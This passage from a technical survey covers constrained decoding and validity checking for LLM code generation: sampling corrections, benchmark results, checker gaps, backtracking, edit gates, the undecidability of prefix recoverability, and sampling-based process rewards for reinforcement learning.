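where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first pass and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. In the semicolon example, the estimate is 1 with probability 0.16, 0.5 with probability 0.24 and 0.2 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.4, the true Z. Single estimates are noisy, but an estimate that is right on average is enough for sequential Monte Carlo.

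**Markov chain methods** start from one finished program and revise it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues cut the program at some point, let the model write a new ending under the mask, and compare the two versions. They always accept the new version if its weight is at least as high as the old one's, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. The ratio needs a further adjustment when the cut isn't at the beginning. In the example, a move from an A program to a B program always succeeds, while the reverse succeeds once in 90 attempts. Every intermediate version is valid, so the developer can stop at any time, but stopping early leaves some of the distortion. After ten complete rewrites, 34% of the programs would still open with A.

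### What the corrections gained on code

Two of the studies ran the same test. Both used Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct to turn questions into SQL database queries, enforced SQL's grammar, and counted a query as correct if it returned the right results.

| Method | Loula and colleagues | Lipkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| Masking or redrawing | 55.9% | 56.9% |
| Free writing, invalid queries discarded | not tested | 60.0% |
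| Weights without resampling | 59.7% | not tested |
| Weights with resampling | 59.6% | 60.8% |

Correcting the proportions raised masking's score by almost four percentage points in both studies. But discarding invalid queries did nearly as well as the weighted method of Lipkin and colleagues, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Discarding was also faster, taking 2.76 seconds per question instead of 5.33, even though it generated ten queries and the weighted method only five. Redrawing alone took 1.07 seconds. If the model already writes a language well, a developer should try sampling and discarding before anything more elaborate.

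Discarding invalid outputs stops working when valid ones are rare. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a model for test scripts for the database engine SQLite, under a grammar that demanded some unusual lines. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts were valid. They then gave scripts from each constrained method to a fuzzer, a program that varies its inputs to trigger as much of the tested code as possible. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 28.3% of SQLite's branches starting from masked scripts, 29.9% from ASAp's, and 33.7% from the best Markov chain method's. Variety matters in fuzzing, so it should favour methods that restore the model's own spread of outputs. However, scripts from the Markov chain variant closest to the desired distribution didn't lead the fuzzer to the most branches.

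Özgü and colleagues measured how close each method came to the desired distribution, but not whether the outputs were correct. On 14 small grammars for bit-vector formulas, their correction reduced the distance to a quarter or a fifth of masking's on average. The version that needs less computation took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On SQL, the correction reduced the distance for three of four queries and increased it for the fourth. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample with the full SQL grammar, which is too slow for ordinary use.

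Larger gains came from checks that used more information about the task. In one task, Loula and colleagues had a model state a goal in a planning language. With grammar masks alone it got 8.6% right, and adding weights left this essentially unchanged at 8.3%. The complete method, which also simulated a known correct plan to see whether it reached the stated goal, got 41.9% right. On Python data-science problems they used no grammar, because Llama 3 70B reliably wrote code that parsed. Running each partial program on the task's test case and dropping those that crashed raised accuracy from 21.3% to 40.7%. Both checks use information that a syntax or type checker doesn't have, so these gains are weak evidence for the value of validity checks alone.

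### When the checker itself is the problem

All these corrections aim to sample from the programs the checker accepts, so even a perfect sampler will never produce a good program that the checker wrongly rejects. This matters for interpreting the ten-point loss that Biagiola and colleagues measured for Qwen-2.5-32B under the TypeScript type checker. A defender of constrained decoding could argue that either better sampling or a more complete checker would remove the loss, so the method itself isn't at fault.

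The case for better sampling is reasonable up to a point. Suppose the model starts to call a helper function that would be defined later, and the checker blocks the call. Masking leaves the model with only the few odd programs that begin the same way and still pass. A corrected sampler would mostly write a loop instead, which may be perfectly good. Biagiola and colleagues found signs that constraints do push models toward odd programs. At low sampling randomness, the constraint made programs significantly less likely under the model on 22% of tasks and more likely on 2%. On tasks solved both with and without the constraint, they found no difference in likelihood.

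But the correction can only help if the model has an alternative that the checker accepts. On 40 of the 159 HumanEval tasks, the checker accepted none of the ten programs that Qwen wrote freely. Almost all of Qwen's programs compile, so most of these must have been false rejections. The loss of about ten points corresponds to about 16 tasks, so these 40 tasks could account for all of it. On these tasks, a corrected sampler would have to find programs that the model rarely or never writes. More randomness might produce some of them, and it did help a little. At a medium setting, constrained accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.1%, while accuracy without the checker stayed at 81.9%. Nobody has run the corrected samplers with this checker, but these results suggest that they would recover only part of the loss.

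Training the model to write what the checker accepts also recovered only part of the loss from constrained generation. Constrained Qwen rose to 77.6%, still more than four points below the unconstrained model. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap nearly closed, but mostly because the unconstrained model got worse.

The evidence for a fuller checker is stronger. Biagiola and colleagues had models write configuration files in TOML, a simple format for which they could build a complete grammar, and then removed individual features from it. This table gives the share of files that matched the reference exactly:

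| Grammar | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| No optional spaces anywhere | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |

With the complete grammar, the harm and the strongest model's benefit both disappear. That model made syntax errors in only 0.2% of the files that finished in time.

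How much of a language a checker leaves out doesn't reliably predict how much it harms the output. Leaving out comments, a whole language feature, did no harm, but forbidding a single optional space before an equals sign ruined the 80B model's output because models habitually write that space. Most of that collapse came from runs that hit the 60-second limit, so a faster implementation or a longer limit might reduce it. Even so, the result is another reason to test a checker on the model's own output.

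No one has a complete and exact checker for full TypeScript or Rust. A team with a partial checker can do as Mündler and colleagues did and generate code without the constraint first, then apply it only when regenerating programs that fail to compile.

### Going back further than one token

Masking can be seen as the shortest possible step back, to just before the rejected token. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) places masking at one end of a range and ASAp at the other, since ASAp returns to the beginning after every error. The paper's own method steps back to a randomly chosen point, usually a recent token where the model's prediction was uncertain. Stepping back further means regenerating more code but gives the model a better chance to undo the choice that caused the error.

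The number of tokens a model must generate to produce a valid program depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, each token is invalid with probability 0.5%, independently, and the checker detects each error immediately. Starting over after every error takes 345 tokens on average, including discarded ones. Returning only to the start of the current statement, with 20 tokens per statement, takes 211. At an error rate of 5%, full restarts take about 570,000 tokens on average, and returning to the start of the statement takes 358. Full restarts are practical only for short programs or models with low error rates.

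A statement is a natural unit to return to. *IterGen* (2024) also lets a developer move backward and forward through the output by grammar symbol, for example to the last column name in a SQL query. It reports an average improvement of 18.5% over earlier techniques on text-to-SQL. *ROCODE* (2024) combines backtracking with program analysis to stop an early error from spoiling the code written after it. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) puts several search strategies into a common framework, including best-first search, which keeps all unfinished versions and returns to the most promising one when a check fails. Unlike the corrected samplers, best-first search looks for the single most probable valid program and does not try to preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid programs.

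After backtracking, a model sampling with little randomness will often write the rejected text again, so most systems need some way to discourage repetition. *IterGen* lowers the probability of what the model wrote before, which can distort the model's distribution at the first new token, according to the paper's limitations section. Banning the rejected text outright is risky because, if the check was wrong, the ban would permanently block good code.

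The rewritten unit also has to start early enough to include the line that needs repair. In the Rust example with the borrowed header, the error became certain on the fourth line but the sensible repair was on the second, so a system that rewrites only the current statement would never find it.

### Refusing an edit

A coding agent usually works on existing files by proposing an edit, which a tool applies before returning the result to the model. The edit is a convenient point for a check because the file should normally be complete afterward, so an ordinary parser or compiler can check it without placeholders. If the edit breaks the file, the tool restores the old version and prompts the model for another edit.

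A gate that rejects edits when a check fails should compare the errors before and after each edit. Otherwise, an old mistake elsewhere in the file would block unrelated edits. For syntax, the rule "no new errors" is nearly harmless, since an agent can almost always split its work into edits that each leave the file parseable. For example, the gate can safely reject an edit to `maxOf` that deletes the loop's closing brace.

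Type checks need different handling because code may fail them partway through a valid change. To rename `maxOf` to `largest`, an agent may change the definition first and the calls afterwards. In between, every call refers to a function that no longer exists. A strict type gate would reject that first edit, and would also reject changing the calls first. The agent could pass by changing everything in one edit or by temporarily keeping both names, but it would be doing so only to satisfy the gate. A better rule is to report type errors after each edit and require a clean result only when the agent declares the task finished.

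The gate can also give the model the reason for a rejection, which a mask can't do. When the type checker blocked `isPalindrome`, the model received no explanation and continued with `isNaN`. An agent that reads "cannot find name `isPalindrome`" can define the function, then repeat the edit. The message should help most when the cause is far from the rejected text, as with a missing definition or a borrowed value. For a missing bracket, the rejection and the line number may be enough.

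In the Rust experiments of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, every rejection came with the compiler's message, so the results don't show how much the message adds to a bare rejection. Even with the message, the weaker models often wrote the rejected code again. A gate therefore needs a limit on repeated rejections. Once the agent reaches it, the tool can accept the edit with a warning, which does little harm if a compiler and tests will check the finished program anyway.

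## Why a well-typed prefix may be beyond repair

A prefix can pass a type check and still never become a correct program, for any of these reasons:

| Obstacle | Example | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No well-typed completion exists, and the checker missed this | a function must return a type that nothing in scope can produce | a more exact type checker |
| Well-typed completions exist, but all of them are wrong | `maxOf` started at 0 and has already returned `best` | an analysis of what the code does |
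| A correct completion exists, but the model doesn't write it | the model declared its loop counter constant and keeps trying to change it | running the model from that prefix |

### Types that no expression has

After `let y: T =`, the program needs an expression of type T, called an inhabitant of T. The type inhabitation problem is to decide whether a type has an inhabitant in a given type environment. An exact prefix checker has to solve this problem, because the prefix has a well-typed completion exactly when T has an inhabitant.

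For `number` the answer is easy, since `0` always works. Type variables have no literals, which makes them harder. Suppose for now that the language has only variables, functions and calls, with no recursion or exceptions, and compare two unfinished functions:

```ts
function apply<A, B>(f: (a: A) => B, x: A): B { return
function convert<A, B>(x: A): B { return
```

`apply` can be completed with `f(x)`, which has type B. In `convert`, the only value in scope is `x`, and nothing turns an A into a B, so no completion will type-check. Both headers obey the typing rules, so a checker that looks only at finished parts accepts both.

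A search can settle such cases. For a function type, it adds the parameters to the environment and looks for the result. For a type variable such as B, it picks a name in scope that yields a B, then looks for that name's arguments. In `apply` it picks `f`, which needs an A, and `x` supplies one. If the scope held only a function from B to B, looking for a B would lead back to looking for a B with the same names in scope, so the search can give up there. Every type it looks for is part of a type in the original problem, and there are finitely many of these, so the search always ends.

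Inhabitation is therefore decidable for these simple types, but deciding it can take very long. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known method is fast in every case. *Inhabitation in Simply-Typed Lambda-Calculus through a Lambda-Calculus for Proof Search* (2016) gives a later decision procedure and shows how to decide whether a type has only finitely many inhabitants.

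Statman's result was about logic. If the function type from A to B stands for "A implies B", an expression of a type is a proof of the matching statement. The type of `apply` stands for "if A implies B and A holds, then B holds", which is provable. The type of `convert` stands for "any statement implies any other".

Richer types correspond to stronger logics. System F is a small calculus whose generic functions can take other generic functions as arguments. TypeScript can express its types; for example, a function can have a parameter of type `<T>(x: T) => T`. Martin Löb proved in 1976 that the matching logic is undecidable, so no algorithm solves inhabitation for System F. *Typability and Type Inference in Atomic Polymorphism* (2021) cites a simpler proof by Dudenhefner and Rehof from 2019. Inhabitation is also undecidable for intersection types, which give one expression several types at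 once. *Inhabitation for Non-idempotent Intersection Types* (2017) credits that result to Paweł Urzyczyn and describes restricted versions that are decidable.

Some type systems allow an exact compiler but not an exact prefix checker. *What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism* (2021) compares several systems between simple types and System F, including one in which a type variable can stand only for another type variable. Type checking is decidable in that system, but inhabitation (whether a given type has any term) is undecidable.

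Full TypeScript has ways around uninhabited types. The body of `convert` can throw an exception, return `x as any`, or call itself with `return convert(x);`, which type-checks and never ends. A well-typed completion therefore nearly always exists, but it may be useless. In practice, when a checker accepts a prefix that can't be completed, the cause is usually a shortcut in the checker, such as ignoring a half-written name.

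### Code that no completion can correct

In the version of `maxOf` that starts `best` at 0, the model can still recover after the loop by ignoring `best` and writing `return Math.max(...xs);`. Once it writes `return best;`, nothing later in the body can change the answer.

For a prefix that ends between two statements of the body and calls nothing undefined, a general condition separates these outcomes. Suppose the tests look only at the returned value. For an input list i, let m(i) be its maximum and σ(i) the values of all variables at the end of the prefix. The prefix is recoverable if both of these hold:

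- for every i, execution either reaches the end of the prefix or has already returned m(i);
- if two inputs i and j both reach the end with σ(i) = σ(j), then m(i) = m(j).

The second condition is that the variables still contain enough information to work out the answer. It holds after the loop from 0 because `xs` is unchanged. It fails if the function begins with `xs.length = 0;`, which is legal TypeScript and empties the list. The variables are then identical for the inputs [3] and [7], but the function should return 3 for the first and 7 for the second. Calling `xs.sort();` also changes the list but keeps all its elements, so the function can still find the maximum.

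The type checker accepts all of these ways to start the body of `maxOf`:

| Start of the body | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the loop from 0 | yes | later code can use `xs` again |
| the loop from 0, then `return best;` | no | lists of negative numbers have already produced 0 |
| `xs.length = 0;` | no | the input is gone |
| `while (true) {` | yes | the loop body can still return the right answer |
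| `while (true) {}` | no | execution never gets past the loop |
| `console.log(0);` | depends on the tests | later code can't remove printed text |

Unit tests for `maxOf` usually don't check what it prints. But if the task is to print the maximum and the tests compare the whole output, no later code can fix a program that has already printed a stray 0. The text printed so far must match the beginning of the expected output for every input.

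An unconditional return doesn't always settle the result. If the model writes `return largest(xs);` before defining `largest`, it can still define `largest` correctly further down, because the return statement only determines which function computes the answer.

### How the language changes the answer

In Python, a function definition is a statement that runs and binds a name, so a second definition replaces the first:

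```python
def max_of(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

def max_of(xs):
    return max(xs)
```

Tests that run after the whole file has loaded will call only the second function, so the prefix was still recoverable after `return best`. Almost any faulty function in Python can be replaced in the same way, including one that empties its input or loops forever, provided nothing calls it before the replacement.

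TypeScript rejects two implementations of a function with the same name in the same scope. The core language of Mündler and colleagues similarly treats a function or variable declaration as well typed only if its name isn't already in the type environment. If a team requires its code to compile, a wrong `maxOf` can't be replaced by a later declaration in the same scope once its body is closed. Because of this rule, two equally bad prefixes can get opposite verdicts.

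This makes "some correct completion exists" a poor standard for finding a bad step. In the TypeScript version, a programmer would blame `let best: number = 0;`, but the prefix stays recoverable through that line and the whole loop, until `return best;`. A check that reports the first unrecoverable step would therefore flag `return best;`, even though the correct solution ends with the same statement. In Python, the check would report nothing.

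Defining correctness as passing the tests weakens the standard further. If the tests contain only three lists, a completion that checks for those lists and returns three stored answers counts as correct. The probability that the model will finish correctly from each prefix is more useful for choosing between steps, and it can be estimated by sampling completions.

### Why no checker can decide recoverability

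Even this weak standard is impossible to check in general. Suppose the model starts `maxOf` with a search for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  let n = 1n, sum = 0n;
  while (sum !== n) {
    n += 2n;
    sum = 0n;
    for (let d = 1n; d < n; d++) if (n % d === 0n) sum += d;
  }
```

The `n` in `1n` marks an integer with no fixed size limit. If the search ends, `return Math.max(...xs);` completes the function correctly. If it never ends, nothing the model adds to the body will run, so no completion that compiles can be correct. Mathematicians don't know whether an odd perfect number exists, so nobody can currently say whether this prefix is recoverable.

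Any self-contained program can replace the search in this construction. A procedure that could decide whether any given prefix is recoverable could therefore also decide whether any given program ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A checker can still recognise many cases, such as the closed `while (true) {}`, but it must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

A time limit on the tests removes this obstacle in principle, because each test then has a definite result and only a bounded amount of new code can run before the limit. But a checker would still have to search through an astronomical number of completions. Finding one that passes is enough to prove a prefix recoverable, but proving it unrecoverable requires showing that all of them fail.

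### Checking a set of programs against a rule

*ChopChop* offers a way to check more than types when the developer can state a suitable rule. It represents a prefix s as a set of programs, PrefixSpace(s), containing the syntax tree of every program that starts with s. For a rule φ, the check is then:

is there some t in PrefixSpace(s) for which φ(t) holds?

Researchers in program synthesis call this question realizability. Because the rule works on trees, it doesn't itself have to deal with half-written names, brackets or operator precedence.

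The paper's introductory task is to write a sum of odd integers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. The check has four steps:

1. The lexer lists how the last number might end. It is either 2 or a longer number that starts with 2.
2. The parser builds the set of possible trees. The set is infinite because more numbers may follow, but it has a finite description that refers to itself: a member is 1 plus one of those numbers, or any member of the set plus another integer.
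3. Functions called pruners remove trees that break a rule. One removes trees that contain even numbers, and another removes those with an odd total. When a pruner returns to a part of the description it has already processed, it links to the earlier result instead of starting again.
4. The last step determines whether anything is left. It begins by treating every part as empty. A choice becomes non-empty when one of its options is, and a sum when both its sides are. The step repeats until nothing changes.

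The prefix `1+2` passes because it can still become `1+221`. The paper says that the branch with a longer second number is empty, but its own example `1+221` is in that branch. If the model adds a plus sign to make `1+2+`, the second number can only be 2. Every tree then contains an even number, so the check rejects the plus sign.

Realizability, meaning whether a prefix has a completion that obeys a given rule, is undecidable in general, even when the rule is easy to check on a single program. A pruner may therefore keep some trees that it should remove. For type checking, *ChopChop* uses a pruner that keeps every well-typed program in its TypeScript fragment and some ill-typed ones. The pruner ignores the details of types nested more than three levels deep, so it can miss a dead end that depends on them. No such types appeared in the generated programs. The paper says that no exact checker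 can exist for this problem, but the proof it cites is about checking whole terms in System F, which has a richer type system than the fragment.

#### Comparing completions with a reference program

The other test domain addresses programs that are well typed but wrong. Models had to refactor small expressions in a language with arithmetic, function calls and `let`, while keeping their meaning. For example, this program computes the distance between two points:

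```
sqrt (pow (x2 - x1) 2 + pow (y2 - y1) 2)
```

An acceptable answer might start with `let dx = x2 - x1 in` and then use `dx`. To recognise such answers, the tool builds an e-graph, a compact record of the many expressions that can be derived from the original using rewrite rules such as x + y → y + x. The pruner keeps only the trees in this record. When the model finishes a `let`, the tool adds a rule that replaces `x2 - x1` with `dx`. While a `let` is unfinished, the pruner removes nothing, because the final expression need not use the variable, just as `maxOf` need not use a bad `best`.

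CodeLlama 7B, constrained only by a grammar check, was given `start + (end - start) * scale` and produced a program for `end * scale - start * scale`, without the final `+ start`. The equivalence check would not allow the program to end there. The grammar check also allowed the same model to write an English sentence about its refactored program, because a row of words parses as function calls. The equivalence check rules this out because the original program doesn't use those words as names.

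The experiments used DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B and 13B at five levels of sampling randomness. There were 10 refactoring tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks from MBPP. These are the totals across all three models and five levels:

| Method | Equivalent programs (of 150) | Equivalent, with code delimiters (of 150) | TypeScript that compiles (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 26 | 781 |
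| Grammar only | 0 | 39 | 651 |
| *ChopChop* | 118 | 124 | 932 |
| Checker of Mündler and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 1,035 |

The zeros are partly due to formatting. Models often added explanations, which made the whole answer invalid, so a second version of the prompt asked them to mark where the code began and ended. The language was also unfamiliar to the models. The large gains for *ChopChop* are less surprising than they look, because the constraint enforces exactly the experiment's criterion for success. But its rewrite rules were only slightly too strict. Among 600 programs written without the equivalence check, a manual review found only eight equivalent programs that the rules missed.

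The TypeScript figures count programs that compile, whether or not they are correct. The grammar check did worse than no constraint, probably because it covered only a small part of TypeScript and blocked other valid code. The paper attributes the higher score of Mündler and colleagues' checker to its wider coverage of the language.

On the TypeScript tasks, *ChopChop* added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 that CodeLlama 13B needed by itself, more than doubling the time. The paper describes such overhead as very small, which may be true for a short refactoring but not for a long program.

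An equivalence check needs a correct program to start from, so it suits refactoring, and perhaps translation if someone writes rules that relate the two languages. It can't help a model write `maxOf` from a description, because a developer with a correct version would already have the answer. The small language also has no loops, so even comparing two versions of `maxOf` would require a much larger set of rules.

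### Completions that the model doesn't find

A recoverable prefix is of little use if the model never writes the completion that saves it. *ChopChop* describes such a case, simplified here:

```ts
const divisors: number = x / 25;
while (divisors > 1) {
```

The model has started a loop that should count `divisors` down, but it declared the variable with `const`. A type checker accepts this code until the loop assigns a new value to `divisors`. A correct completion still exists, because the loop body can copy the value to a new variable, do the whole computation there and return. According to the paper, models typically don't recover from such conflicts. They add whitespace, comments or other useless code, and in the worst cases nest arithmetic so deeply that the checker runs out of time.

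A forced token can create the same problem in a single step. In an example from *AdapTrack*, a model completing a library call wrote `matrix_` and then gave `rank` 99.59% of the probability. The constraint forbade `rank` but had allowed `matrix_` because the permitted name `matrix_power` starts the same way. The model then chose `matrix_power` with a probability of 57.70%, compared with only 0.20% without the constraint. The program could still be completed, but the model was now writing code for a function it would rarely have chosen without the constraint.

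Li, Rahili and Zhao found a similar problem in sLua. Comments in ordinary Lua start with two hyphens, which sLua doesn't allow. When the model started to write a comment, the checker accepted the first hyphen as a minus sign and rejected the second. The model then had to continue a subtraction instead of a comment, and it repeated meaningless text until it reached the token limit. In another run, the checker rejected what the model would otherwise have returned, so the model wrote `return true and` and continued from there. All these prefixes had short valid completions.

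Mündler and colleagues suggest ending loops like the one CodeLlama entered after the blocked `.sort` by limiting the complexity of expressions. The model would still have to find a correct way to continue.

Training gives further evidence that the model, not the prefix, causes many of these failures. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned models on code that their checker accepts. The number of constrained runs that hit the time limit fell by 53% to 73%, and the number that ran out of tokens fell by 74% to 94%. The checker did not change, so valid completions already existed, and the trained models were better at finding them.

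### How often models recover from an early mistake

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, tested whether code models can recover from a faulty prefix. They took correct Python solutions to HumanEval tasks and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They kept the change only if it made the whole program fail its tests, then cut the program off somewhere after the changed operator. This produced 1,896 faulty prefixes, all syntactically valid.

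CodeGen 2B completed 54.9% of the original prefixes correctly but only 3.1% of the faulty ones. It solved 9.3% when given only the task and the function header, so it did worse with a faulty start than with no start at all. Dinh and colleagues note that a correct continuation is often still possible. Because the tasks are in Python, the model could in principle have replaced nearly all of these functions by defining them again.

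The low rate comes partly from the design. The original continuation fails by construction, so a model that overlooks the changed operator and continues as usual will fail too. This is a fair test of whether models notice such a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often a typical mistake is fatal. CodeGen is also a small model from 2022, so the 3.1% can't be used to predict how current models would do.

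The position of a mistake may matter as well. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) simulated hardware faults in a Phi model after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 decoding steps while the model solved maths and programming tasks. The model was less likely to recover from early faults. The paper attributes this to early tokens, which often set the direction of a solution, while later ones fill in details. This is only indirect evidence about faulty code, because a hardware fault is different from an ordinary coding mistake.

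Even a sound prefix can lead a model into a mistake it has learned. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) shows GPT-3.5 completing Java code that needs one iterator for each of two objects, `p1` and `p2`. The correct completion was obvious, but the model used `p1` again for the second iterator, as the original programmer had done before fixing the bug.

The mistakes in these experiments came from an operator change, a simulated fault or someone else's code, so the experiments don't measure how often a model repairs a mistake it made itself while writing. A model's own mistake may be harder for it to detect, because it assigned that text enough probability to generate it.

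### When the model can edit

So far, the model could only append text. The proof that a failed check rules out success depends on this, because it assumes that the finished program still starts with the rejected prefix. If the model can also change earlier lines, the finished program doesn't have to start with that prefix. Any text is then recoverable in principle, since the model can delete everything and start again.

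Validity is then no longer a necessary condition for success. Suppose an agent has to change `maxOf` so that it takes a list of objects, each with a `value`. It changes the parameter first:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: { value: number }[]): number {
  let best: number = xs[0];
```

The second line now assigns an object to a number variable, so no appended text can make the program well typed. The agent next changes `xs[0]` to `xs[0].value` and then adapts the loop, which makes the function valid again. The failed check showed only that some existing text had to change, and the agent was already about to change it.

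A more useful measure for an editing model is how much work remains. `let best: number = 0;` needs a change of a few characters, while a program built on the wrong algorithm may need a complete rewrite. If only the first breaks a typing rule, a type checker ranks the two in the wrong order.

Dinh and colleagues also measured what happens when a system may revise the faulty prefix. These are their results for CodeGen 2B, including a second set of prefixes from real submissions to programming contests:

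| Treatment of the prefix | Changed operators | Real submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the faulty prefix | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Delete the faulty code and start again | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Rewrite the most suspicious line, then continue | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Continue, then repair the finished program | 23.6% | 4.7% |
| Continue the sound prefix | 54.9% | 37.8% |

The system looked for a suspicious line by comparing each token's probability with that of the model's most likely token at the same place. A second model, InCoder 6B, then rewrote the line with the largest gap. On the tasks with changed operators, this solved eight times as many as continuing the faulty prefix. It helped much less on real submissions, where deleting the faulty code worked better. The tool for repairing finished programs was designed for mistakes such as wrong operators, so the tasks with changed operators favoured it.

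Backtracking lets a model revise earlier code, but going back to an earlier token removes all the good code after it, while an edit can change one line and keep the rest.

Editing a program's text doesn't undo the effects of code that has already run. If an agent runs `xs.length = 0;` in an interactive session, deleting the line won't restore the list's elements. An agent that runs code as it writes can only add to the sequence of executed commands, so the analysis of lost inputs and printed output still applies.

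## Estimating recoverability by sampling completions

No checker can decide recoverability in general, but a developer can gather evidence about it by having a model write K completions of the prefix and running the tests on each finished program. If at least one program passes, that proves the prefix is recoverable. If all K fail, the prefix may be unrecoverable, or the model may have missed a correct completion.

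Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, used this test to produce process rewards for code. They labelled the lines of generated programs with it, trained a second model (a process reward model) to predict the labels, and used its predictions in reinforcement learning.

### Searching for the first bad line

Each step is one line. The model writes a program of T lines, and the procedure looks for the first line after which no sampled completion passes. Testing every prefix could take K × T completions, so Dai and colleagues use a binary search, an idea they take from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024):

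```
low = 1, high = T, first_bad = T + 1
while low ≤ high:
    m = midpoint of low and high, rounded down
    draw up to K completions of lines 1 to m, stopping if one passes
    if one passed: low = m + 1
    otherwise:     first_bad = m, high = m - 1
label every line before first_bad +1 and the rest -1
```

The search is valid for true recoverability because every shorter version of a recoverable prefix is also recoverable. For example, if lines 1 to 20 have a correct completion, then lines 11 to 20 followed by that completion are a correct completion of lines 1 to 10. The true labels are therefore a run of +1 followed by a run of −1, and one test in the middle settles about half of them. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses the same property to rule out everything that starts with a prefix once that prefix is ruled out.

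With K = 20, the value used in the experiments, a 32-line program needs about five rounds and so up to 100 completions, each of which must be tested, instead of 640. Programs in one of the study's datasets averaged about 13 tokens per line, which gives about 400 tokens for 32 lines. If a typical completion is half the length of the program, labelling the program requires generating up to 20,000 more tokens.

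### When sampling gives the wrong label

If each completion passes with probability p, all K sampled completions fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 5% and K = 20, this is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so such a recoverable prefix is wrongly labeled unrecoverable more than a third of the time.

| Chance that one completion passes | Chance that all 20 fail | Completions needed to cut this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
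| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

The binary search spreads such an error to other lines. Suppose line 29 of a 32-line program is the first unrecoverable one, and 5% of completions from line 16 pass. The search tests line 16 first and has a 36% chance of rejecting it. If it does, it skips the later lines, and the 13 recoverable prefixes from line 16 to line 28 all get the label −1.

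Success rates can also rise from one line to the next, which breaks the order that the search relies on. The rate for a prefix is the average over all the next lines the model might write, so a good next line raises it. Suppose a task needs a trick that the model seldom writes. Only 2% of completions from line 10 pass, but 80% pass once line 11 contains the trick. A test with twenty completions would almost certainly accept line 11 but would reject line 10 about two times in three, so the labels depend on which of the two lines the search tests.

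The appendix to Dai and colleagues' paper contains an example of a false alarm. The program had to read a list of forbidden passwords and print the shortest string that none of them contains. The search accepted everything up to the end of a helper function and rejected the next line, `def generate_strong_password():`. But a bare function header can't make this program unrecoverable, because the input is already stored in variables and the model can still write any function body. The trained reward model scored the header +0.87, and its scores turned negative only two lines later. Training on many programs may average out some of the search's random errors, though this is a single example.

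An estimate that differs from true recoverability isn't always worse. In the `maxOf` that starts `best` at 0, exact labels mark only `return best;` as the error. But a model that has already written the loop will nearly always return `best`, so completions sampled before that line will probably fail too, which puts the estimated error closer to the real mistake.

### Training the reward model

Dai and colleagues first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on about 30,000 coding problems. They saved four versions of the model during the run and labelled programs from each, so that the data would resemble what a model writes at different stages of training. They then trained the reward model to predict the label by minimising the squared error.

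The choice of training data made a large difference. For Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance in-house model, they collected labels for 838,000 programs and then tried several subsets. These are the results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems:

| Data for the reward model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reward model | 28.2% |
| All labelled programs | 26.9% |
| Without tasks on which the search found no good prefix | 27.8% |
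| Only tasks with mixed results | 26.9% |
| Only failed programs with at least one accepted prefix | 29.8% |

Three of the four selections did worse than using no reward model, and the hardest tasks may explain why. About a quarter of the programs came from tasks on which the search found no good prefix in any program. On these tasks, the search rejects even the first line of code, which may only read the input, so the label reflects how hard the task is for the model rather than anything about that line. These labels also required the most completions, because every round used all 20. At about four rounds per program, the search used roughly 16 million completions on data that the best selection excludes.

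### What the step rewards added

The training algorithm, PPO, uses a value model, a network that predicts from an unfinished output how much reward will follow. Dai and colleagues used the process reward model in two ways, as the starting point for the value model and as a source of reward at the end of each line. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total reward for a program is

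R = R_tests + λ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where R_tests is 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 otherwise, and rₘ is the predicted label, between −1 and 1, of the prefix that ends with line m. The weight λ is 0.25 for a failing program and 0.025 for a passing one. A failing program can therefore earn at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so step rewards never make failure worth more than success.

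| Model | Step rewards | Value model start | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | no | 73.8% | 62.4% | 27.5% |
| | no | yes | 75.4% | 63.1% | 29.6% |
| | yes | no | 76.0% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| | yes | yes | 74.3% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
| Doubao-Lite | no | no | 65.1% | 61.9% | 28.2% |
| | no | yes | 69.8% | 63.3% | 28.2% |
| | yes | no | 70.0% | 62.1% | 28.9% |
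| | yes | yes | 70.9% | 63.8% | 29.8% |

Combining step rewards with the better value model initialization gave the best result in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Qwen on HumanEval, which did worse with both than with either alone. With the better initialization already in place, step rewards added only 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench for Qwen and 1.6 for Doubao-Lite. The table gives no error ranges, so this is weak evidence that the step rewards themselves help.

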